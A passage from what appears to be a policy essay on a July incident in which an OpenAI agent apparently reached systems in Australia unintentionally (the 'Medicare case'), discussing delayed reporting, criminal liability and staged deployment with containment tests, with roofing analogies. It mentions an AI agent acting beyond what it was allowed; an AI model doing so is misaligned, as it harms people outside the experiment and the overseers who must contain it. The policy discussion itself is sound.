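The delay in telling Australia is different because no clear legal rule covered it, but there was still a duty to report promptly. A roofer who puts a ladder through a neighbour's skylight while nobody is home should tell the neighbour before it rains, whether or not a regulation sets a deadline. A rule adds a deadline, a place to report and a penalty. It also removes the temptation to spend another week checking the facts, because a company that reports quickly no longer has to wonder whether its competitors are keeping quiet.

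Moor's conceptual vacuum is most evident in criminal law. Laws against hacking mostly concern people who mean to get in, and it seems that nobody at OpenAI meant to get into anything. Australia's deputy prime minister said the Medicare case raised questions about whether the company had broken the law, and the prime minister later avoided saying it hadn't. A news report reposted as HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the question may never reach a court. The proposed offence of failing to prevent harm avoids the question because it depends on what the company did, not on what the agent intended. The ordinary law of liability determines who has to pay for such incidents.

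None of the three answers to the policy vacuum is enough on its own for agents of this kind. Existing duties cover most of what went wrong in July, but they did not make OpenAI tell anyone promptly, and they don't give outsiders a way to check its account. Staged deployment is the best approach for cars, because they stay on the streets their owners choose and other people can see their crashes. Developers of the most capable agents should first have to show that they can keep a test contained and stop it quickly. Until they can, waiting is sensible, because even a first-stage failure can reach people who have never heard of the experiment.

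The roofing firm has an easier decision. It can reasonably ask the manufacturer or a regulator how often to inspect what its robot has learned, but they may not have an answer yet. Even so, it can close the pavement, start with one low roof, and call the manufacturer as soon as tiles end up somewhere unexpected.
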